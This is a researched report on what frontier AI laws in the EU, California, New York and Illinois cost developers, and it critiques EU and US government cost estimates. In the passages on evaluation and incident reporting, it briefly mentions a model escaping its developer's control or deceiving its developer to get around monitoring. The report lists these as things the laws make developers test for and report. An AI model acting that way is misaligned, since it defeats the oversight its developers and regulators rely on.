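# What frontier AI rules cost developers, and whether smaller developers bear more of the burden

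## What must developers of the largest AI models do, and which duties cost money?

Frontier AI regulation applies to companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union adopted the first broad law of this kind, the AI Act, in 2024. California followed with SB 53 in 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in the summer of 2026. All four laws require developers to document their models, manage the risk of severe harm and report serious incidents to a public authority. This work takes staff, computing time and sometimes outside help. A common objection is that small developers must spend nearly as much on compliance as large ones, despite having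 far less money.

### Training compute and thresholds

The four laws identify the largest models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each operation is one FLOP. Training a typical language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for its strictest duties. The three US states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Their count includes later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass the threshold after its first training run has ended.

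Compute is a rough measure of danger, but it is convenient in a statute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. California treats its compute threshold as provisional. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

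### Coverage and duties

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of rules. The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many tasks and be built into many other companies' products. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The state laws also have two tiers, but they divide them by the developer's revenue.

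| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Companies that put such a model on the EU market; the Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training data | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | All of the above, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk reduction, cybersecurity and serious-incident reports | August 2025 |
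| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | All: transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework, risk-assessment summaries | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also an ownership and contact statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | January 2027 |
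| Illinois | Same as California | As New York, but the statement is yearly. Large: also a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

The Act's provisions on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, warns that these "simple" requests were less simple than their title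 suggested. Answering them also costs developers money, which is easy to leave out of an estimate.

The Act states its duties in general terms. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

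New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no audit duty, but Illinois law does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists 2027 as the start date for the state disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules, and 2028 for the safety framework and audit. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the framework and the audit have the later date, so the transparency report and the 72-hour incident report appear to start in January 2027 with the rest of the law.

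### Five kinds of work

The duties in the table come down to five kinds of work: documentation, evaluation, security, incident reporting and outside review.

The documentation duties cover the most separate items. For the EU, engineers record how they designed and trained the model, what data they used, and how much computing and energy it took. The company gives this file to the AI Office on request. Engineers also write a guide to the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it. Lawyers draft the copyright policy, and data staff compile the public summary of training content. The basic transparency report that the states require takes far less work. Its seven items include the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, and a developer can satisfy the duty by including them in the model card it publishes at release anyway.

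A safety framework takes more effort. It is a published account of how a developer assesses and limits severe risks, and in all three states it must address ten subjects, including the point at which a capability becomes dangerous and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Policy staff can write the document, but researchers and senior managers have to agree to it, because the law requires a large developer to follow what it publishes. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

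Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, above all whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or could escape its developer's control. Machine-learning engineers build and run the tests, which use computing time, and specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security write the tasks and judge the answers. The EU directly requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The three states each require a large developer to describe its own approach, follow it and publish a summary of the results, but none prescribes a particular test. Developers in those states therefore have some control over how much they spend on evaluation, and some incentive to commit to less of it.

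Security work protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Security engineers restrict access, watch for intruders and harden the data centre, and some of this requires new equipment. The EU requires adequate protection for both a systemic-risk model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The states require only that the framework describe how the developer secures *unreleased* weights. The cost of this group of duties is the hardest to estimate, since a company that has spent a large sum training a model has its own reasons to prevent theft.

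Most of the expense of incident reporting is in being ready to report. Someone has to monitor the models, recognise a qualifying event and reach a lawyer in time, including at weekends. The report itself looks cheap to produce. In Illinois it needs a date, the reasons why the event qualifies and a short plain statement. Qualifying events should also be rare. They include death or injury after a theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes a standing on-call arrangement much harder to avoid. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent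 risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice sets first deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

Large developers in the three states must send the authorities summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Illinois also requires them to run an anonymous channel for employees' warnings. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the law, requires the company to update the employee on its investigation every month and pass the warnings to its directors and officers every quarter.

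The laws differ most on outside review. Only Illinois requires an annual audit. The auditor must be financially independent of the developer and have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency section. The law does not require the auditor to run new tests on the model, so the audit may be more a review of records than a second evaluation. The developer pays the auditor's fees, and its employees spend time gathering unredacted files, hosting on-site reviews and preparing a redacted report for publication within 30 days.

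California and New York require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how much they were involved in its assessments. California has since passed SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027 and sets up independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Hiring one is voluntary, so an estimate of what SB 53 costs should leave out the fee. The EU's AI Act does not require an annual audit, but signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to bring in independent evaluators for systemic-risk models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

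### What counts as a cost

Compliance cost is what a developer spends on staff, services, computing and equipment to meet a legal duty. It excludes fines, since a company that complies pays none, and income lost to a delayed release, although a developer may care about that just as much. Incremental cost is the part of compliance cost that the developer would not have spent without the law.

A developer's compliance cost can be much larger than its incremental cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that a law requires developers to test every new model for catastrophic risks and publish a summary, and that doing this properly takes 30 person-months per model. That is the compliance cost for every developer. One developer already has a testing team that does 27 person-months of this work for the company's own reasons, so its incremental cost is three person-months per model, mostly for writing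 up results in the required form. Another has no such team, so its incremental cost is the full 30, plus ten person-months of recruitment before the first test.

The legislatures of California and New York described a similar situation in nearly identical findings, which declared that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. If so, the framework duty adds little for those companies but could add a good deal for a newcomer. The findings don't cover whether the same companies already had audits or 72-hour reporting in place. A company may also have built its testing team partly because it expected regulation, and without a law it could disband the team in a bad year. Counting only the three extra person-months leaves out the loss of that option.

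A fixed cost stays about the same whatever the size of the developer or model, while a variable cost grows with size. The seven-item transparency report is close to a fixed cost because, for example, listing supported languages takes no longer for a model with ten times the compute. Testing may be partly variable if a larger model costs more to run or has more capabilities to check. New York charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the regulator's expenses, but the New York State Senate text does not define what the shares are proportional to. The charge could therefore be fixed, if the shares are equal, or variable, if they are based on revenue.

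Costs also differ in how often they arise. Recruiting a team and writing the first safety framework are one-off costs. Annual audits, framework reviews and quarterly summaries recur for as long as the company stays in the business, and the transparency report recurs with every new model. A recurring cost can still be fixed, since an annual audit fee might be the same for a company of any size.

### Four choices behind an estimate

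Two analysts can produce very different figures for the cost of AI regulation without either making a mistake, because each must make four decisions before adding up the costs.

The cost of complying with the AI Act depends on which duties are counted. The Act regulates both general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems, which are applications in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. Their duties differ, so a cost figure for a high-risk system should not be used for a general-purpose model. The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives their new dates as December 2027 and, for systems inside regulated products, August 2028.

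A law's cost is measured against a world without that law, but the baseline has to include other laws as well as voluntary practice. Davis Wright Tremaine call the three state laws "substantially harmonized", and the ten subjects of the safety framework are nearly word for word the same in each. A developer that has written a framework for California has therefore done most of the work for New York and Illinois. Each state's framework duty looks expensive compared with no regulation, but adding up the three totals would count the same document three times. If California's SB 53 is already in the baseline, New York's law adds little beyond faster incident reports, the disclosure statement and the share of the regulator's costs.

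A safety framework covers the whole company, a transparency report covers one model and an audit covers one year. In the invented example, testing takes 30 person-months per model. A developer that releases two models a year needs 60 person-months annually, and the one without a team needs 70 in its first year because it also has to recruit. Only the annual figures can be compared with an annual budget.

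Lastly, an analyst must choose whether to compare a cost with the expense of training one model, a year's research spending, revenue or headcount. A small developer's burden may look heavy on one measure and light on another. Suppose the developer without a testing team has 100 employees, the one with a team has 3,000, and each releases two models a year. Leaving recruitment aside, the work that the rules add takes 5 percent of the small company's annual staff time and less than 0.02 percent of the large one's, a ratio of 300 to 1. Counting all compliance work, including the testing that the large company would have done anyway, lowers the ratio to 30 to 1.

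## Where do the EU's compliance cost figures come from, and do they apply to large models?

Most of the figures cited for what the AI Act costs companies, including several that contradict each other, come from one study. The European Commission ordered it from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to support the impact assessment that accompanied its April 2021 proposal for the Act. An impact assessment is a government's estimate, made before a law passes, of the law's effects on businesses and society. The study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), estimated that the planned rules would cost €29,277 a year for an AI system that had cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17 percent of the development cost.

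### How the study reached €29,277

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, which many European governments use to estimate the cost of the paperwork a law creates. The analyst lists the tasks a rule requires, looks up in standard tables how many minutes each one takes, and multiplies the total time by an hourly wage. The team took the tasks from five requirements in a 2020 Commission white paper, used the German government's time tables, and assumed a wage of €32 an hour. They then added allowances for extra staff, software and services.

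| Requirement | Hours of work | Cost of those hours | Added staff, software and services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

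The estimate is less precise than the count of minutes makes it look, because that count produces little more than a third of the total. The remaining €18,300 is made up of round allowances for a fifth of a data scientist's working year (€12,800), outside security testing (€5,000) and software (€500).

The wage is also doubtful. Most of the experts at a workshop in October 2020 told the team that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, but the team kept it. Doubling it to €64 would raise the total to about €53,000, or 31 percent of the development cost. In practice the percentage would rise by less, because higher wages would also make the system more expensive to develop. The team left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, saying that these vary too much from company to company.

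The €170,000 comes from price guides on the websites of firms that sell custom AI, where prices ran from about $6,000 to $300,000. Renda and colleagues considered the exact value unimportant because they wanted a percentage. If a system cost twice that much to develop, they counted it as two units and doubled the compliance cost. They assumed that compliance costs grow in proportion to development spending and did not test this, so the 17 percent can't be used to determine whether those costs are mostly fixed.

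The Commission used these numbers in its own impact assessment but left out the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, because competent companies test their products anyway, and the €7,764 for human oversight, because that cost falls mostly on the customer who uses the system. It then deducted about a third of the rest for work that companies would do without a law. This left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, less than a quarter of the study's €29,277. The study's figure is close to the full cost of compliance, while the Commission tried to estimate only the additional cost to the developer.

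### The separate figure for quality management

A quality management system is the set of written procedures, responsibilities and records by which a company shows that it controls how a product is made. The Commission's proposal required every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. Renda and colleagues estimated its cost separately, from much less evidence. They interviewed Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. When they presented the cost figures for this example at a workshop, six of the eleven people who responded considered them the most realistic.

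A company with no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and certify a first product. The largest item is building the system, at €80,100 to €160,100. Audits, information security and documentation make up most of the rest. Keeping the system running would then cost €71,400 a year, with €62,400 for one full-time employee's salary and €9,000 for a yearly outside audit.

Only a company starting from nothing would pay all of this. The study estimates that a company that already has a quality management system would still pay €117,750 to €174,800 for the first product, because it has to adapt the system, pay for a new audit and set up information security to match.

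Renda and colleagues also estimated what a smaller company would pay, assuming that half of most set-up costs are fixed and half grow with the number of staff, and that yearly costs are entirely fixed. On these assumptions, a company with no existing system pays €264,400 to €401,450 in its first year if it has 100 employees, and €216,000 to €319,000 if it has 50. Halving the staff lowers the bill by only about a fifth, so the cost per employee rises by around 60 percent. This is the study's most direct support for the view that small companies carry a heavier burden, but it is weak because the result follows from the half-and-half split, which the researchers chose for simplicity.

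### The €31 billion estimate and the replies to it

A few months after the proposal, the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry, published a far larger estimate. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller put the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. A small or mid-sized company with one high-risk product would face costs of up to €400,000. Tech Monitor gave €10.9 billion as the fall in investment, so the yearly cost and the lost investment may be one figure used twice.

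In its September 2021 response, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, the think tank CEPS called the €31 billion figure grossly exaggerated and pointed to two errors. Mueller had applied the 17 percent to all spending on AI, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 percent of the total. Mueller had also made no deduction for "business as usual", the work that companies do without being told to.

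| Assumptions | Cost to the EU economy, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| High forecast of AI spending, all AI systems, no deduction for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| The same, with the deduction | €24.2 billion |
| The same, with the deduction, high-risk systems only (10 percent) | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with the deduction, high-risk systems only, low forecast of AI spending | €1.0 billion |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission's 10 percent was arbitrary, and that the sectors on the Act's high-risk list make up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. CEPS and a Commission official both replied that the Act regulates particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not most other school software. This reading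 of the proposal seems right to us, and it makes 35 percent an upper limit. Even at 35 percent, Mueller's total would fall from €31 billion to about €11 billion.

Nobody has measured the 10 percent either, and CEPS conceded that other researchers could reasonably dispute it. The €2.4 billion covers only the five requirements. The five-year total is €4.4 billion if, as the study assumed, an outside body examines every high-risk system before sale.

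The deduction for work companies already do led to an argument about whether the law was needed. Mueller said the case for a law is weaker if companies already do most of what it requires. The Commission official replied that protecting rights and safety could not depend on companies' good will. The two positions are compatible, since most of the law's costs and benefits come from companies that would otherwise do less.

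Each side is partly right about the €400,000. CEPS objected that the number does not appear in the study and guessed that Mueller had added €330,000 and €71,400. But Renda and colleagues add up the same items for a company of 100 people in its first year and get €401,450. The better objection is that Mueller applied this figure to a smaller company. The small business in the Center's report has at most 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, and the study's highest figure for 50 employees is €319,000. Mueller also compared the €400,000 with one year's profit, of which it would take 40 percent, although most of the cost arises only once. From the second year, the €71,400 would take about 7 percent.

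Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, later asked the Parliament's own analysts for a substitute assessment. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, he wrote that a quality management system would cost "at least €400,000", although the study had given that figure as the maximum. He made stronger points in questioning the use of a single €32 wage, the omission of legal fees, and the failure to consider small companies that might give up on AI because of the expense.

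The Commission had left the cost of building a quality management system out of its totals. Its official told Tech Monitor that a company having to build one from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case". The official said most of the companies concerned were already subject to product safety law, had such systems in place and would incur no additional costs. This fairly describes a company that makes medical devices or lifts, but it fits a young software company much less well. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, and its developer may never have needed a quality management system before. The claim that companies with existing systems would pay nothing extra also conflicts with the study's estimate of at least €117,750. Mueller replied that the Commission's reasoning favoured established companies and that, if it was confident, it should offer to reimburse the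 others.

### Four estimates for the same company

The consultancy Intellera looked more closely at small firms in 2022. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues modelled a company with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and €23.2 million in revenue. They calculated its compliance cost in four ways.

| Scenario | How the cost is calculated | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
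| 1 | The study's 17 percent applied to all revenue, plus certification | €3,977,779 | 17.3% |
| 2 | The 17 percent applied to research and development only, plus certification | €610,947 | 2.7% |
| 3 | Software subscriptions, 4 percent of research and development, plus certification | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| 3b | As scenario 3, with publicly funded support centres doing part of the work | €229,444 | 1.0% |

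For the same company under the same law, the highest cost estimate is 17 times the lowest. Compliance under Scenario 1 would require the equivalent of 71 full-time employees, almost half the company's workforce. The authors considered this hardly feasible and attributed the result to the study's use of the whole AI market as its base. A company's revenue also pays for activities such as customer service, which create no compliance work. Basing the estimate on research spending instead of revenue lowers it by 85 percent.

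Pellegrino and colleagues preferred scenario 3, but it also has gaps. The 4 percent is the midpoint of a range of 2 to 6 percent, which they base on evidence they say they collected but did not present. They excluded the one-off cost of setting up the necessary systems, which is the largest part of the quality management figure in the 2021 study. They also treated the €71,400 as a software subscription, although in the original it covered a salary and an audit. The €301,200 is therefore best read as a rough running cost. Pellegrino and colleagues asked for further research to test the model against real companies.

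They also doubted that development cost predicts compliance cost well. They argued that the number of data sources, the volume of training data and the number of users would probably predict it better, but they could not find enough information on any of these to use them.

### Why these figures do not fit large models

All of the estimates so far concern high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations that followed the proposal, so Renda and colleagues could not have estimated its cost in their 2021 study. Their method would also have excluded it, because they assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users and would affect companies further up the supply chain only indirectly. The general-purpose chapter puts duties directly on some of those companies, the developers of the underlying models.

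The study also covers different tasks from those required of model developers. Human oversight of a system in use accounts for more than a quarter of the €29,277 and has no direct equivalent among the duties on models. The study has no entry for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for a copyright policy or for a public summary of training data. Its €5,000 allowance for outside security testing is meant for a €170,000 product, so it isn't useful for estimating what it takes to protect the weights of a model that cost a thousand times as much.

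At 17 percent, a model that cost €100 million to develop would count as 588 units and cost €17.2 million a year in compliance. Nothing in the study supports a number that large. It is probably far too high for documentation, which does not take 588 times as long for a model that is 588 times as expensive, but it could be too low for dangerous-capability testing, which a small hiring tool doesn't need.

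The quality management figure is also hard to apply to large models. It describes a medical-device company with 100 employees, and the chapter on general-purpose models does not require a quality management system, although a safety framework similarly consists of company-wide procedures that someone has to write and maintain. An estimate by the non-profit The Future Society is a better starting point for a rough idea of the cost to developers of large models.

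### What the Commission has published since

The Commission does not appear to have published a cost estimate for the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Its most detailed later figures accompanied the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals from November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Its table of savings gives no figure for the duties on general-purpose models. The closest item is the €3.7 million a year that public authorities would save if the AI Office took over supervising certain systems built on such models.

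The document does explain a similar gap. The Act requires companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they use, a duty known as AI literacy. The impact assessment did not cover this duty because lawmakers added it to the Commission's proposal later. The same explanation applies to the general-purpose chapter. The Commission has since produced a cost figure for AI literacy, but it seems not to have tried to produce one for the duties on models.

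The savings depend on some generous assumptions. Replacing the literacy duty with encouragement from governments accounts for €222.75 million a year, more than half of the higher total. The Commission assumed that the duty would make each of 222,750 companies using AI spend an extra €1,000 a year on training. It described the €1,000 as an upper average and gave little evidence for it.

Postponing the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready accounts for another €68 million to €204 million in savings. The Commission started from its 2021 totals of €100 million to €500 million a year for compliance and about €100 million for verification. It then surveyed companies that had joined the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early compliance, and concluded that a lack of standards would raise these costs by 34 percent on average. The survey answers average 34 percent if the 40 percent of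 respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives about 57 percent, which would put the saving at €113 million to €340 million. The Commission may therefore have understated the benefit of postponement, at least if its 2021 totals were right.

The Commission also used the 2021 study to estimate a smaller saving, from its proposal to simplify documentation for "small mid-caps", companies just above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized firms. It took the study's costs for documentation and user information, about €8,000 together, and assumed that 1,250 companies would each save a quarter of that, or €2.5 million a year overall. Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from relief for smaller companies, including simpler technical documentation. That figure matches the sum of the documentation and literacy savings, but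 literacy accounts for 99 percent of the total.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The German AI Association (2026), which represents AI companies, cited that figure in a statement on the AI part of the package as a measure of "the genuine scale of the problem", although it covers the whole package, including changes to data and cybersecurity law. The Commission's estimate of the savings from the AI Act changes is much smaller, and three quarters of its lower end comes from the literacy duty, which has little to do with developing models.

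The postponement has since taken effect, and the first high-risk duties now begin in December 2027, so no one can yet check the €29,277 figure against what companies actually spend. Developers of general-purpose models have been paying to meet their own duties since August 2025, but there is no official estimate of the cost.

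## What do US government estimates count, and what do they leave out?

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed that developers of the largest AI models and owners of very large computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. The European Commission does not appear to have published an estimate for any duty on developers of the largest models. A year after the BIS proposal, California's legislature published figures for SB 53, but those cover only what the law would cost the state.

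### The federal estimate of 5,000 hours

The rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have covered anyone in the US who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the threshold that the three states now use. It would also have covered anyone who acquired a computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

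Each quarter, a company would email BIS a list of the training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions about the training, the security of the model weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would get 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company that stopped this kind of work would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had stopped.

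The rule would have made companies report their tests and security measures without requiring any particular ones. The 5,000-hour estimate therefore covers collecting information and writing it up, but not testing a model or protecting its weights.

BIS did not explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours. It had sent companies a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024 and could have asked how long their answers took, but it cited no such data. The total also fits poorly with BIS's range for the number of companies. Fifteen companies would each spend 333 hours a year, or about two months of one employee's time, while five would each spend 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. The range starts at zero companies, which would mean no hours. BIS may have had 15 companies in mind or picked a round total. It also attributed the hours to "new respondents" without saying whether that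 included the companies it had already surveyed.

BIS gave no dollar figure, but multiplying its estimate of hours by an hourly wage produces one. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, quotes three hourly wages that economists used for a California privacy rule. The table uses these wages and an assumed rate of $300 an hour, which allows for benefits, overheads and the high pay of AI specialists.

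| Hourly rate | Cost per company if 15 report (333 hours each) | Cost per company if 5 report (1,000 hours each) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer, $42.67 | $14,200 | $42,700 |
| Software developer, $91.14 | $30,400 | $91,100 |
| Lawyer, $100.61 | $33,500 | $100,600 |
| Assumed full cost of an AI specialist, $300 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Differences in both the number of companies and the wage make the highest estimate about 20 times the lowest. Even the highest is roughly the cost of one employee.

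Federal law also requires an agency to analyse a rule's effect on small businesses, unless it certifies that the rule will not significantly affect a substantial number of them. BIS certified this, reasoning that small businesses rarely have access to so much computing power and describing all the companies above its thresholds as well-resourced technology companies. This is probably right under its definition of small, which went up to $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. The certification doesn't cover a developer that earns, say, $100 million a year and competes with Google, because such a company is not legally small.

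The rule never took effect, so nobody can compare the 5,000 hours with the time companies would have spent complying. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version. In June 2026 the White House chose a voluntary arrangement, under which companies give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, CyberScoop reported.

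### Was 5,000 hours too low?

Three trade associations told BIS that its estimate, an average of 333 hours, was too low. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) says the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association, which has nearly 400 member companies, wrote in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that its members' experience pointed to considerably more time, and it worried about the effect on start-ups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and also concluded that the estimate was too low.

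None of the three offered its own number, though their members were the companies most likely to have one. The best reason to think the estimate was low came from the Chamber: a report would need contributions from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as from lawyers for each of those teams. The estimate of 333 hours a year allows about 83 hours for each quarterly report, or around two working days for each of five teams if they contribute equally, including time spent on BIS's follow-up questions. That seems tight for a first report, but less so for a later one in which little has changed.

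BIS's figures imply an average of at least 333 hours per company, since fewer companies would mean more hours for each. The Chamber also mistakenly called 333 hours the "maximum" that BIS expected per company.

All three groups asked for less frequent reporting. The Chamber wanted one report a year, and the other two would have accepted one or two. Going from four reports a year to two or one would have cut the cost whatever the true number of hours was, but probably by less than half or three quarters, because each report would have more changes to cover. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* instead criticised the computing thresholds, on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank behind the €31 billion estimate for the EU. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked for more extensive quarterly reports on behalf of the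 Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

The only dollar estimate from a critic came from Peko Wan, chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Rinehart reports that Wan told a trade publication compliance could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At a software developer's wage, that would pay for about 6,250 to 8,950 hours, so each company would spend more time than BIS expected of the whole industry. Without a breakdown, there is little reason to prefer this figure to the official one.

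Federal estimates of this kind have often been incomplete or inaccurate. In *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 50 largest information requests at each of four agencies. Of the 200 requests, 76 had no dollar value for people's time, although the White House budget office requires one. The estimate for one request was as much as $270 million too low, and the estimate for another was more than 12 million hours too high. Commerce was not among the four agencies, but BIS's estimate also omits the dollar value of people's time.

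Where agencies had no data on how long a task took, they relied on professional judgment, and their estimates could be far off. The Food and Drug Administration assumed that a pharmacist needed five seconds to give a patient a medication guide. It raised this to three minutes after a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists would have to print the guide first. GAO found evidence that agencies had consulted the public beyond the standard notices for 113 of the 200 requests, but only six of those consultations covered the time estimates.

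The audit is a good reason to distrust the 5,000-hour estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate was too low. GAO found errors in both directions and did not time anyone doing the work. The two largest errors were mistakes in arithmetic or record-keeping that reviewers missed.

### Asking language models instead

Rinehart also tried to check the official number by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the rule and estimate the hours needed to comply.

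| Source | Hours in the first year | Compared with BIS |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, shared among 15 companies | 333 | |
| ChatGPT | 280 | 16% lower |
| Grok | 380 | 14% higher |
| Claude | 1,140 | 242% higher |

Rinehart ran the same exercise on two California privacy rules and concluded that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources. The results for the BIS rule don't support that conclusion. One model's estimate was below the official figure, another's was close to it, and the average of 600 hours is high only because of Claude's estimate. At a software developer's wage, the three estimates range from about $25,500 to $103,900.

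The experiment is weak evidence mainly because the models had no records of how long such work takes. They could list plausible tasks and assign hours to each, but an analyst at BIS could do that too. Their answers may also reflect their training data, including official estimates and industry complaints about those estimates. Rinehart took the idea from a study in which researchers gave language models interviews with 1,052 real people and checked how well the models reproduced those people's attitudes and behaviour. His test had no interviews with compliance officers and no real answers to check against. Today's models are much more capable than those of March 2025, but they would have the same problem. Rinehart called the estimates "heroic" and presented them as a gut check.

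### What SB 53 costs California

When a bill reaches an appropriations committee in California, the committee's staff write a fiscal analysis, an estimate of what the bill will cost the government. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) gives the following costs.

| Item | Estimated cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight staff at the state justice department, plus consultants | $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year | State |
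| Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster | $2.5 million | State |
| Running CalCompute, if it goes ahead | Unknown, possibly significant | University of California, partly offset by donations |
| Enforcing whistleblower protections | Unknown, possibly significant | State labour commissioner |
| Court cases | About $1,000 per hour in court | State courts |
| Safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reports and audits | No estimate | Developers |

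The $2 million would pay for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries to receive developers' reports, investigate incidents and enforce SB 53. It doesn't include developers' own compliance costs, and the cost of reading a report is little guide to the cost of preparing it, particularly when the report summarises months of testing. CalCompute has even less to do with compliance, since it is meant to give start-ups and researchers access to computing power.

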